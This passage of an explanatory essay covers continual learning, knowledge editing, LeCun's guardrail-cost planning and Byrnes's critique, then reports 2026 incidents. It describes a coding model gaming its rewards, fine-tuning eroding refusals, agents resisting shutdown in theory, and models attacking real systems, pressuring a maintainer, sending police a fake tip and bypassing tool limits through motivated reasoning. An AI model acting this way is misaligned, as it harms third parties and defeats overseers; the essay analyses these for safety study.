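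W′ = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, because the two copies of uᵀk cancel. ROME computes u so that the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

A single edit can sometimes ruin a model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for studying such edits, reproduced a known failure by editing a model to place China in Antarctica. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. The divisor uᵀk and the size of the change to W were both three orders of magnitude outside their normal range. Earlier researchers had linked such collapses to edits whose subject is a single token at the start of the prompt.

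A successful edit may also leave related facts unchanged. If an edit changes a user's home from Leeds to Cardiff, the model should also stop placing them in England. *SAKE* (2025) tested this on models that process sound, making one edit after another. On questions about connected knowledge, most methods scored below 27.5%, the score expected from random guessing. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports better results from presenting each new fact in a story and training the model on questions that take several steps to answer. Over five successive batches, the model forgot a little of what it had learned from earlier batches, but its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, did not measurably fall.

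Long series of edits do more harm. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five combinations of model and editing method, applying 1,000 edits to each with published settings. Three of them fell to between 21% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. One method, MEMIT, ruined a Mistral model but left a Qwen model at 60.5%. Throughout these runs, the models kept giving the edited answers every time and a standard check on neighbouring facts looked normal, so neither test would have revealed the damage.

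Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer an explanation for why repeated edits damage a model's general abilities. A weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input much more than others, and general abilities depend heavily on the strongest directions, which repeated edits gradually disturb. The researchers' remedy, REVIVE, protects those directions from each edit, and it preserved substantially more of the models' general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Other methods had deteriorated badly by 4,000 edits on models with 7 billion and 8 billion weights, according to *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026).

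### Networks that update a memory as they read

Some researchers have built weight updates into the network itself. The idea comes from test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on each input before making a prediction. The input needs no labels, because the model can train on a task such as filling in missing parts of it.

*Titans* (2025), from Google, combines a transformer that attends only to recent text with a small second network, M, that serves as long-term memory. The main network stays frozen, while M changes its own weights as it reads. From each new token the system computes a key k and a value v, and M learns to return v when given k. Leaving out one term, the rule is

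M ← (1 − α) M − η ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

If M already returns something close to v, the gradient is small and M changes little. A surprising token changes M more. The factor 1 − α makes old content fade. The missing term carries over part of the previous change, so M also changes noticeably on text just after a surprise.

Titans handled texts of more than two million tokens, but Google published no code with the paper. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, found that several unstated design choices made the results hard to reproduce.

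Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Nested Learning*. In an ordinary transformer, attention takes in every new token, but the weights never change after training. Their model, Hope, adds memory that updates at speeds between these extremes. It passes each token through a chain of blocks, and a block with period C collects gradients for C tokens and then updates its weights once. Blocks with shorter periods adapt and forget faster. Hope also contains a version of the Titans memory that sets its own learning rate and rate of forgetting.

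The researchers compared how well these designs find items hidden in long texts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for texts of 16,000 tokens. Hope-Attention keeps Hope's chain of blocks but uses ordinary attention in place of the Titans memory.

| Task | Transformer | Titans | Hope | Hope-Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Find a number | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 94.4 |
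| Find a long random identifier | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| Find one item among similar ones | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 60.8 |
| Answer several queries | 29.8 | 9.4 | 14.2 | 30.6 |
| Find several values for one key | 21.5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 24.8 |

The transformer beat both Titans and Hope by a wide margin on all but the easiest task. Attention keeps a separate key and value for every token, while a fixed-size memory has to compress them and loses exact details first. Hope-Attention roughly matched the transformer, so the best design on these tests still relied on attention for exact recall.

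Hope did better at learning tasks one after another. The researchers converted Llama 3 models, the largest with 8 billion weights, by assigning different update speeds to their blocks and training them on another 15 billion tokens. On three tests that kept adding new categories of text to recognise, the converted models beat elastic weight consolidation and the same Llama models learning only from examples in the context window. In another test, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from their training. The ordinary model lost most of its gains when it had to learn both languages, while Hope with three update speeds kept nearly all of its own.

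Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was no breakthrough, because it was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He added that people still have to feed such systems neatly packaged data. Hope's fast memories also start each new text from a state fixed in training. Unless an operator saves their later state for each user, they work more like a compressed context window than persistent memory.

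The successor, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), is meant to make them last by adding a phase in which the model takes in little or no new text. The model first activates unused weights in its slower parts and trains them to reproduce what the faster parts have learned. Then, in a stage the researchers call dreaming, it writes its own practice material about the new knowledge and trains on that.

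In one test, a model trained on 200 short passages and then answered questions about them without seeing them again. It got 31.9% right before training and 32.0% after plain fine-tuning. SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data, reached 43.2%, and the best version of the sleep method reached 46.2%. Without dreaming, the sleep method scored 36.2%, so most of its gain came from the practice material that dreaming produces. Even the best version got more than half the answers wrong, although the passages would fit easily in a modern context window.

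*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), published in November, goes further by having a model choose the changes to its own weights. Downes (2026), a commentator on learning technology, thinks it may come to be seen as a turning point. The researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights a damaged copy of itself and had it find and repair the fault. Larger models did this better. Finding the damage is impressive, but a repair has a known right result, the undamaged model, while a lesson from a user has none.

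### Which kind of change needs new weights

The broadest comparison so far is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which started from Qwen3-8B and tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks. Two methods revised the model's written instructions, four retrained its weights, and two made small or temporary updates.

In the first sequence, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Rewriting a prompt can therefore destroy old abilities, as rewriting weights can. Only self-distillation, which trains the model on new data while pulling it towards its own previous answers, ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

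The methods ranked differently when the facts themselves changed. The researchers took monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and trained the model on 500 changed facts at a time, while testing it on others that had stayed the same. Self-distillation did badly, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers did best overall, and improved on new facts without losing old ones. But in a third test, which used company filings to predict whether share prices would rise, the reward was so noisy that reinforcement learning got worse, and self-distillation did well again.

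A method that protects old knowledge also tends to protect outdated knowledge. Memory systems have the same difficulty when a recorded allergy is corrected. Scores for changed facts were low throughout, with GEPA's best at 0.24. For these facts, a note marked with its date still works better.

The results for skills were more encouraging. In a fourth test, agents carried out chains of actions in an email program, with each step depending on the one before. Qwen3-8B at first completed no chains longer than one step, but after training on a stronger model's successful runs, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. A written playbook also raised the completion rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains. All these models are small by current standards and worked without written reasoning, so the methods may rank differently on larger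 models.

### Learning from use in a real product

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as largely static.

Cursor, the coding tool, comes closest to an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrained its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, which took about five hours, the software collected billions of tokens from live use, turned signs of approval or annoyance into rewards, adjusted all the weights, ran automated tests and released the result. In a comparison on live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor had earlier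 used the technique on Tab, which suggests code as people type. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

This shows that a company can train a model on users' reactions several times a day. The process is still a fast version of the usual sequence, because each release is frozen and tested before anyone uses it. The model learns what users in general prefer, but it doesn't retain a particular user's correction from the day before. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, propose a similar loop that uses lessons instead of reactions. Their system extracts general knowledge from its past sessions and then trains that knowledge into the weights.

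Composer also learned unwanted behaviors. The developers at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so it learned to make invalid requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it began asking users questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers caught both problems and changed the rewards. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, which is plausible for code that visibly fails to run, but less so for flaws that users don't notice.

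### What later learning does to trained constraints

Training also produces a model's refusals and its tendency to follow instructions, and stores them in the same weights as everything else the model learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that there is "no firewall" between the weights that make a model safe and those that make it capable. If new learning can overwrite the model's skills, it can also overwrite these safety behaviors.

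Researchers have measured this repeatedly, and it can happen even when the new data is harmless. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) took three models that process speech and trained them further on harmless recordings. Before this training, attempts to get forbidden answers succeeded less than 10% of the time. Afterwards, the rate reached 87% in the worst case, with recordings the researchers had chosen for their effect. Ordinary data would usually do less damage, but a system that learns from whatever its users send may not get ordinary data.

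*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned text models with up to 32 billion weights. Some, but not all, kinds of harmless training weakened refusals. Where refusals weakened, a simple test of the model's internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The model had kept this information but no longer reliably used it to refuse, much like the models that guess even when their internal activity indicates that an answer is missing. A separate check of this activity might therefore still catch harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

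Learning from use could weaken refusals without an attack or a mistake by the developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that refuses requests about a security flaw. Many of the users who object are professionals with a good reason for asking. If the system learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less, including when the person objecting has no such reason. Composer's actual drift towards asking questions shows that live rewards can shift a model's general behaviour in unplanned ways.

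Test results for a model that keeps learning go out of date. A safety institute that tests a frozen model knows the public will use that same model, but a report on a learning model may describe weights that no longer exist. Cursor tested every release, but five hours is only long enough for automated tests, and experts can spend weeks looking for dangerous abilities. With continuous testing, the model may also learn from the tests how to pass them.

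The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it must be retested, logging what it learns, and keeping safety behaviour in a fixed part of the network. It also suggests monitoring the internal mechanisms behind refusal after each update, which could be quicker than trying thousands of prompts. The study of 138 models shows that such a monitor would have to check more than whether a model still recognises harmful requests, because some models recognised them but no longer reliably refused them.

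Constraints enforced outside the weights, such as a mask that blocks forbidden tokens or the Lean proof checker, work the same way no matter how many times the weights are updated.

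## The proposed alternative of planning under fixed cost terms

LeCun also wants the limits on a system's behaviour to hold no matter what it learns. In his design, objective-driven AI, the system predicts the results of possible actions before it acts and scores those results with cost terms that learning cannot change. VentureBeat's *three ways ai is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him saying of such systems that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

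### How the planner chooses an action

LeCun set out the steps in his 2024 Harvard slides. A perception module turns camera images or other input into a state, a set of numbers that describes the current situation. Memory can add information from earlier. A world model takes the state and a proposed action and predicts the next state. It then takes its own prediction and a second action and predicts the state after that. For T actions this produces the states s₁ to s_T, and the planner searches for the actions with the lowest

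total cost = C(s_T) + λ × (G(s₁) + … + G(s_T))

C is the task cost, which measures how far the final state is from the goal. G is the guardrail cost, which is high for unsafe states. G applies to every predicted state, so a plan in which a robot knocks someone over gets a penalty even if the robot ends up in the right place. The weight λ, which the slides leave out, sets how much G counts relative to C. A user's request changes C but not G.

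LeCun says this is identical to model predictive control, a method that engineers have long used to run systems such as chemical plants. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again, which keeps small prediction errors from building up. Engineers usually write the model as equations for quantities like temperature and pressure, but LeCun's system would learn its model from video and other data.

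For long tasks he proposes several levels of planning, with guardrails at every level. For a trip from his New York office to Paris, the top-level plan is to go to the airport, a lower level covers the choice between a taxi and a train, and the lowest covers getting down to the street.

His proposal for conversation still includes a language model. The slides list work on dialogue systems that plan an answer as an abstract representation and then use an autoregressive model to put it into words. That model would write one token at a time, so it could still introduce errors that were not in the plan.

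### Prediction without the details

LeCun thinks a world model should not predict every pixel of a video, because much of what happens next, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable. He proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which one network, the encoder, turns video into numbers called a representation, and a second network predicts the representation of a missing or future part of the video. Training reduces the gap between the predicted representation and the real one, so the encoder learns to leave out unpredictable details. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun compares this to the gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure without tracking individual molecules.

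During training, the encoder can end up producing the same numbers for every input, which makes its output perfectly predictable but useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. V-JEPA 2, the best-known JEPA for video, avoids it by comparing its predictions with the output of a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder.

The detail an encoder leaves out also limits what a guardrail can do. For example, if the encoder drops the thin edge of a glass, no cost term can protect the glass.

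### Two plans and one guardrail

Suppose a robot has two plans for fetching a cup. Plan A is quick and has a task cost of 2, but the arm passes through a space where a person is standing. This counts as one guardrail violation. Plan B goes around the person and has a task cost of 5.

| Guardrail weight λ | Violation predicted for A | Total cost of A | Total cost of B | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
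| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | B |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 5 | A |

With a weight of 2, the planner works as designed and still sends the arm through the person's space. A weight of 4 prevents this. In the last row, the world model underestimates the violation, perhaps because it predicts that the person will step back, and the planner chooses A again. It chooses B only if the weight times the predicted violation is more than 3. At a predicted violation of 0.3, the weight would have to be above 10, and if the model predicts no violation, no weight will make the planner choose B.

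Developers could instead make the guardrail a hard constraint, so that the planner rejects any plan with a predicted violation. They would no longer have to choose a weight, but the planner would still accept a dangerous plan if the model wrongly predicted that it was safe. Developers would also have to specify what the system does when the planner rejects every plan. Stopping usually works for a robot arm, but it may be unsafe for a car on a motorway.

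The world model may also be uncertain. In LeCun's slides, it can predict several possible futures for one plan, and the planner can use either the average cost or the worst. If the model gives plan A a 10% chance of a full violation, then at a weight of 4, A's average cost is 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4, and the planner chooses A. A's worst-case cost is 6, so a planner using the worst case chooses B. But using the worst case helps only if the model predicts the dangerous outcome, and a planner that always assumes the worst might never drive anywhere, since almost any journey could end in a crash.

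Searching through more plans makes the model's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the search covers 1,000 unsafe plans, each of which would beat every safe plan if it were classified as safe. If the model independently misclassifies each one as safe 1% of the time, the chance that it misclassifies at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. When that happens, the planner chooses an unsafe plan, much as picking the highest-scoring of many answers can select one that scores well only because of a flaw in the scoring.

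The design still has an advantage over post-training. A cleverly worded request can get past both the written and the trained rules of a language model. In LeCun's design, a request can change only the task cost, so no wording can remove the guardrail, which is a good answer to his own long-tail objection. An attacker would instead have to cause an error in perception or the world model, for example with an object that the encoder represents incorrectly.

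"Controllable by design" is true of the planner, which only searches for plans with low costs. People are safe only if the costs penalise the right things, the world model predicts violations accurately, and the search does not settle on a plan where the costs or the predictions are wrong. Control engineers can sometimes prove that a machine will stay within its limits, but they need to know the largest error their model can make, which is hard to establish for a network that learned from video. A mask on forbidden tokens avoids this problem because it checks the actual text rather than a forecast.

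LeCun acknowledges much of this in his slides. He concludes that guardrail objectives can make systems "safe by construction", but a few slides earlier he lists learning the cost terms and planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems.

### Byrnes's objection

The most detailed criticism of the cost terms is by Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give AI systems safe motivations. His *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) examines the 2022 paper in which LeCun first described the design in full. In that paper, the costs come from two modules, a fixed intrinsic cost that measures the agent's immediate "discomfort" and a trainable critic that estimates future discomfort. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could include equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as finding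 people's pain unpleasant.

Byrnes argues that the first group of drives would work against human control. An agent that minimises hunger, measured as a low battery, has a reason to prevent anyone from refusing to recharge it. Removing hunger from the list would not help much, because an agent whose goal is to design a better solar cell also has a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

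The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but the paper does not explain how to program them. Byrnes guesses that people would rate video frames for whether nearby humans are happy, in pain or praising the robot, and that developers would train a network on the ratings, freeze it and use its scores as a cost. He then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin while they thank it, which might get an excellent score in every frame.

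He doesn't predict that outcome. He is concerned that the frozen network's scores and the critic's forecasts of those scores both have to be accurate in situations unlike any in the training data. The agent searches for plans that score well, so it is likely to find the situations where these estimates are wrong. Freezing the cost stops it from drifting, as LeCun intends, but also preserves any mistakes in it.

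One reader objected that LeCun's cost module would take the world model's representation as its input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the scoring network generalise but would make labelling harder, because people would have to judge sets of numbers they cannot interpret. The representation also changes as the world model learns, while the cost computed from it stays fixed. Present systems avoid this mismatch by freezing the encoder too. V-JEPA 2 encodes each video frame for its planner as about 360,000 numbers, whose meaning does not change after training. But a system with a frozen encoder can't learn to represent a kind of danger that the encoder misses.

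Byrnes considered penalising plans that lead to unfamiliar situations. He thinks the idea has some promise, but the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning or inventing anything. Another post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture in response.

LeCun did not join the discussion under Byrnes's post. He came closest to answering in his Harvard slides from the following year, where he says that people will solve alignment through trial and error and tests in closed environments, and that they already know how to design objectives for powerful entities because they write laws. This is a reasonable way to make failures rare, but it is not a guarantee by design, and people often find loopholes in laws.

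Byrnes's argument is strongest for a very capable agent with many possible actions and a cost meant to capture human welfare. It matters much less for a factory arm whose guardrail keeps it out of a marked area, because sensors can measure whether the arm is inside. Byrnes also acknowledges that his account of how LeCun would build the social drives is a guess.

### What researchers have built

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes the first substantial test of this kind of planning on real robots. LeCun was one of the researchers, most of whom worked at Meta. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. The resulting world model is called V-JEPA 2-AC.

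The goal is a photograph of the finished task. The planner samples hundreds of possible actions, predicts the result of each, and keeps the actions whose predicted results have representations closest to that of the photograph. It samples new actions close to those and repeats this ten times before moving the arm. Then it takes a new picture and starts again.

The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate recorded robot movements.

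| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The V-JEPA 2 researchers also planned with Cosmos, a much larger model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never managed to pick up and place an object. This supports LeCun's view that predicting in representation space is more practical than predicting pixels.

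The tasks were easier than they sound. For picking and placing, people supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one action ahead. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

V-JEPA 2-AC is itself autoregressive, because it predicts each future frame from its own earlier predictions. Assran and colleagues report that its accuracy falls as the predicted sequence gets longer, which is the weakness LeCun attributes to language models. But the system can discard a bad plan before acting on it, and it corrects its state with a new camera image after every action. In one test, the action with the lowest predicted cost moved the arm only about half as far as needed, an error that replanning can make up for.

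The researchers also limited each movement to about 13 cm because the model's training data contained few larger ones. The limit applies to the action itself, so, unlike a guardrail, it holds no matter how badly the model predicts.

Later systems are larger and perform better. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with up to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. As they used more computing power, prediction error fell in a regular way and success in simulated tasks rose. Only models with at least 2 billion weights kept the gripper closed after grasping an object. Smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. The system needed only one photograph of the goal. The researchers also trained it on its own predictions to reduce exposure bias.

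Other groups have improved the representation and how the system scores plans. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, succeeded in 86.1% of trials on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2. Slot-JEPA succeeded at placing an object 76.7% of the time, and V-JEPA 2.1 never did. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), a real arm completed 85 of 100 trials with a learned score, compared with 60 with a standard predictor that used plain distance from the goal. The arm completed 94 when given a typed instruction instead of a photograph.

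Planning ahead is still difficult on harder tasks. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (November 2026) reports tests of six tasks on a real robot arm, with 20 trials of each. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 24 of the 120 trials. When a cup blocked a drawer, it opened the drawer in three of 20 trials. The researchers' own system, RS-JEPA, learns from practice which intermediate goals the arm can reach. It succeeded in 26 of the 120 trials before practising on the robot and 64 afterwards, so it still failed almost half the time. In 12 of the 20 trials with the blocked drawer, it moved the cup aside and then opened the drawer.

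These results test planning but not safety. The planning formulas in V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA measure only the distance to the goal photograph, with no guardrail term. If the shortest way to match the photograph is to push a glass off the table, the formula penalizes this only to the extent that it makes the final picture differ from the goal. The systems also lack the persistent memory that LeCun asks for. RoboJEPA's predictor can use only the last eight time steps.

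LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has shown less than Meta has. It raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September, Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models and a V-JEPA 2 researcher, confirmed that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. AMI has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, but does not seem to have published a success rate for any task. LeCun also still works with researchers at New York University. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a method they developed for adjusting a world model during planning when its predictions turn out wrong, for instance because an object is lighter than expected.

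### Whether language models lack a world model

LeCun's case for a separate world model assumes that language models lack a good one. In his Harvard slides, he says they have a "limited world model". He told computer vision researchers in a September 2026 keynote that AI systems have a very basic kind of common sense, but nothing like that of people or animals (translated into Chinese in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*).

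He argues there that text alone does not contain enough information. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the senses, roughly as much as all public text on the internet. In 2024 he had estimated that the child takes in 50 times as much data as a language model is trained on. The two amounts are now similar because the new estimate counts more text and assumes that each fibre of the optic nerve carries one byte per second instead of ten. Neither estimate is strong evidence for his argument, because most of what the eye takes in repeats what it saw a moment earlier.

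Assran and colleagues have better evidence for his view. They showed systems a video of someone cooking and tested whether they could predict what the person would do one second later. V-JEPA 2 included the right action in its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The best earlier system, built around a language model with billions of weights, scored 27.6%, and even the smallest V-JEPA 2, with 300 million weights, reached 32.7%. Learning from video helped a great deal. However, the older systems are out of date, and the test measures how well systems predict people's next actions rather than the effects of those actions.

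The same researchers also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model. The combined system set records for its size on several video question-answering tests, but it got fewer than half of the paired questions right on one test of physical understanding. These results show that a language model can use a representation learned from video, so the two approaches are less opposed than LeCun's advice to stop working on language models implies.

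In simple settings, language models can predict the results of actions accurately. In the million-step Towers of Hanoi run, a small model had to state the position of the disks after every move, which is what a world model does by LeCun's definition, and it seldom made a mistake. But the prompt contained the rules, and every state fitted in a short line of text. Language models do worse over long runs, as when Qwen3-8B lost track of a running count amid irrelevant text.

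A language model can also use software to make predictions. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes AMP1, an agent that controls a robot arm through a prompt and a set of tools. To put a banana in a bowl, it fitted a box around the points its camera had measured on the banana. It previews each motion before carrying it out, then checks images and sensor readings before its next decision. The geometry software may do much of the predicting, so AMP1 is evidence of what a complete system can do, not of what its language model knows.

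Together, these results count against the claim that language models have no world model, but they support LeCun's milder wording, at least for physical events that are hard to describe in text. Being able to predict an outcome also doesn't guarantee that a system will check it before acting. In LeCun's design, the planner cannot choose an action without first predicting its result, whereas an agent built on a language model can skip that step unless the software around it requires it.

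## What the evidence means for letting these systems act

In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun used this difference to warn about agents. He said that everyone in AI was talking about agents, but that almost none of these systems could predict the outcome of their own actions. Brown University quotes him calling acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action", and possibly a dangerous one.

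Together with his claims about control, the warning leads to an argument against letting language models act alone:

1. A system acts safely only if it predicts the consequences of its actions and keeps to its constraints.
2. Autoregressive language models do neither reliably.
3. They should therefore not act without supervision.

The argument also requires that nothing outside the model can make up for its failures. A cash machine predicts nothing, yet banks leave it unattended because it can do only a few things and another computer checks the balance before the machine pays out. Likewise, an agent that can read a company's files but not change them can't delete any, however badly it predicts. The argument is strongest against agents that can take a very wide range of actions, such as one with a web browser and a credit card.

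"Reliably" also needs a number, and the right number depends on what happens after a mistake.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

A model that slips in a calculation can correct itself before it gives the answer. An agent that emails a patient's records to the wrong person can apologise, but it can't take them back. Recovery is the best reply to LeCun's error formula for long outputs, and it doesn't help with acts like this. If e is the chance that an action is a serious breach with no remedy, the chance of at least one breach in n actions is again 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1% and n at 1,000, that is

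1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The figure assumes that breaches are independent. If they cluster in a few unusual tasks, fewer users will see one, but the average is still one breach per 1,000 actions. So a company whose agents take a million such actions a day should expect about 1,000 breaches daily.

Many actions are easier to undo, or matter less. Suppose an action gains b if it goes well and costs c if it goes wrong, which happens with probability q. Taking it pays on average only when

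(1 − q) × b > q × c, or q < b / (b + c)

A single reliability score can't show whether an agent is fit to act, because the acceptable error rate depends on the action. Booking a meeting room might save £5 of someone's time and cost £20 to sort out if the agent gets it wrong, so the agent could be wrong almost one time in five and still be worth using. Deleting an old database might also save £5, but cost £500,000 if it turns out to be the live one, so the agent would have to be wrong less than once in 100,000 times. The same rule applies to when a model should abstain, with a wrong answer in place of a bad action.

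### What went wrong in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers found that agents under test had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents involving its Claude models. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released versions. Every prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. No prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

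Mythos 5's run worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious software package in a public repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

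The other two cases were less clear-cut. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet it had found was real, wrongly decided that it was a complete replica, and stopped attacking when it realised its mistake. It may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns Anthropic started from the same transcript. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Agents need a way to give up on a task, just as chatbots need a way to write "I don't know".

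In all four incidents, the hard limit separating the exercise from the internet failed. The prompts gave the models a false description of their surroundings and no rule about which targets were off limits.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had no such barrier. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they can do. In July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of one exercise. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the person running the project into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that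 nobody came to harm.

In this case the instructions were at fault. A configuration error had left the exercise with no apparent solution, and nobody had told the models to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). Cyber Daily reported that it had not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases, whose impact the company judged minimal. They happened on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The developers had told it never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic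 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip, which they flagged as spam. The police later criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

In other cases, Claude models bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own tool for fetching webpages. The tool's limits came from outside the model, as a hard constraint should, but they had a gap, much as a filter that blocks digits lets the word "twelve" through.

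### Replays of the British incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the worst of the AISI cases to find out why the model had attacked. They summarised the transcript as it stood just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person.

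After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three runs out of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

The 16 facts about who would get hurt had no visible effect, while one explicit ban stopped most of the attacks. Mythos 5 could state the harm when asked, which weakens LeCun's claim that language models can't predict the results of their actions, although the clarifications had made the harm easy to state. But nothing made the model take that prediction into account when it chose its next action. LeCun's planner automatically scores a plan worse if it predicts harm. The replays therefore support his demand that a system check the consequences before it acts.

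Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said a real person would suffer. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and slight or absent in the rest.

Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. When asked about the maintainer, Mythos 5 often produced arguments that the person was simulated, and many of them were bad. One was that the maintainer's use of AI coding tools suggested a planted character, although plenty of human developers use them. Some answers cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was artificial. A few cited the maintainer's absence from the list of forbidden targets, though no such list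 could name everyone on the internet.

The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning. They suspect training favoured it because it helped models finish their tasks, but they had too little information about the training to confirm that.

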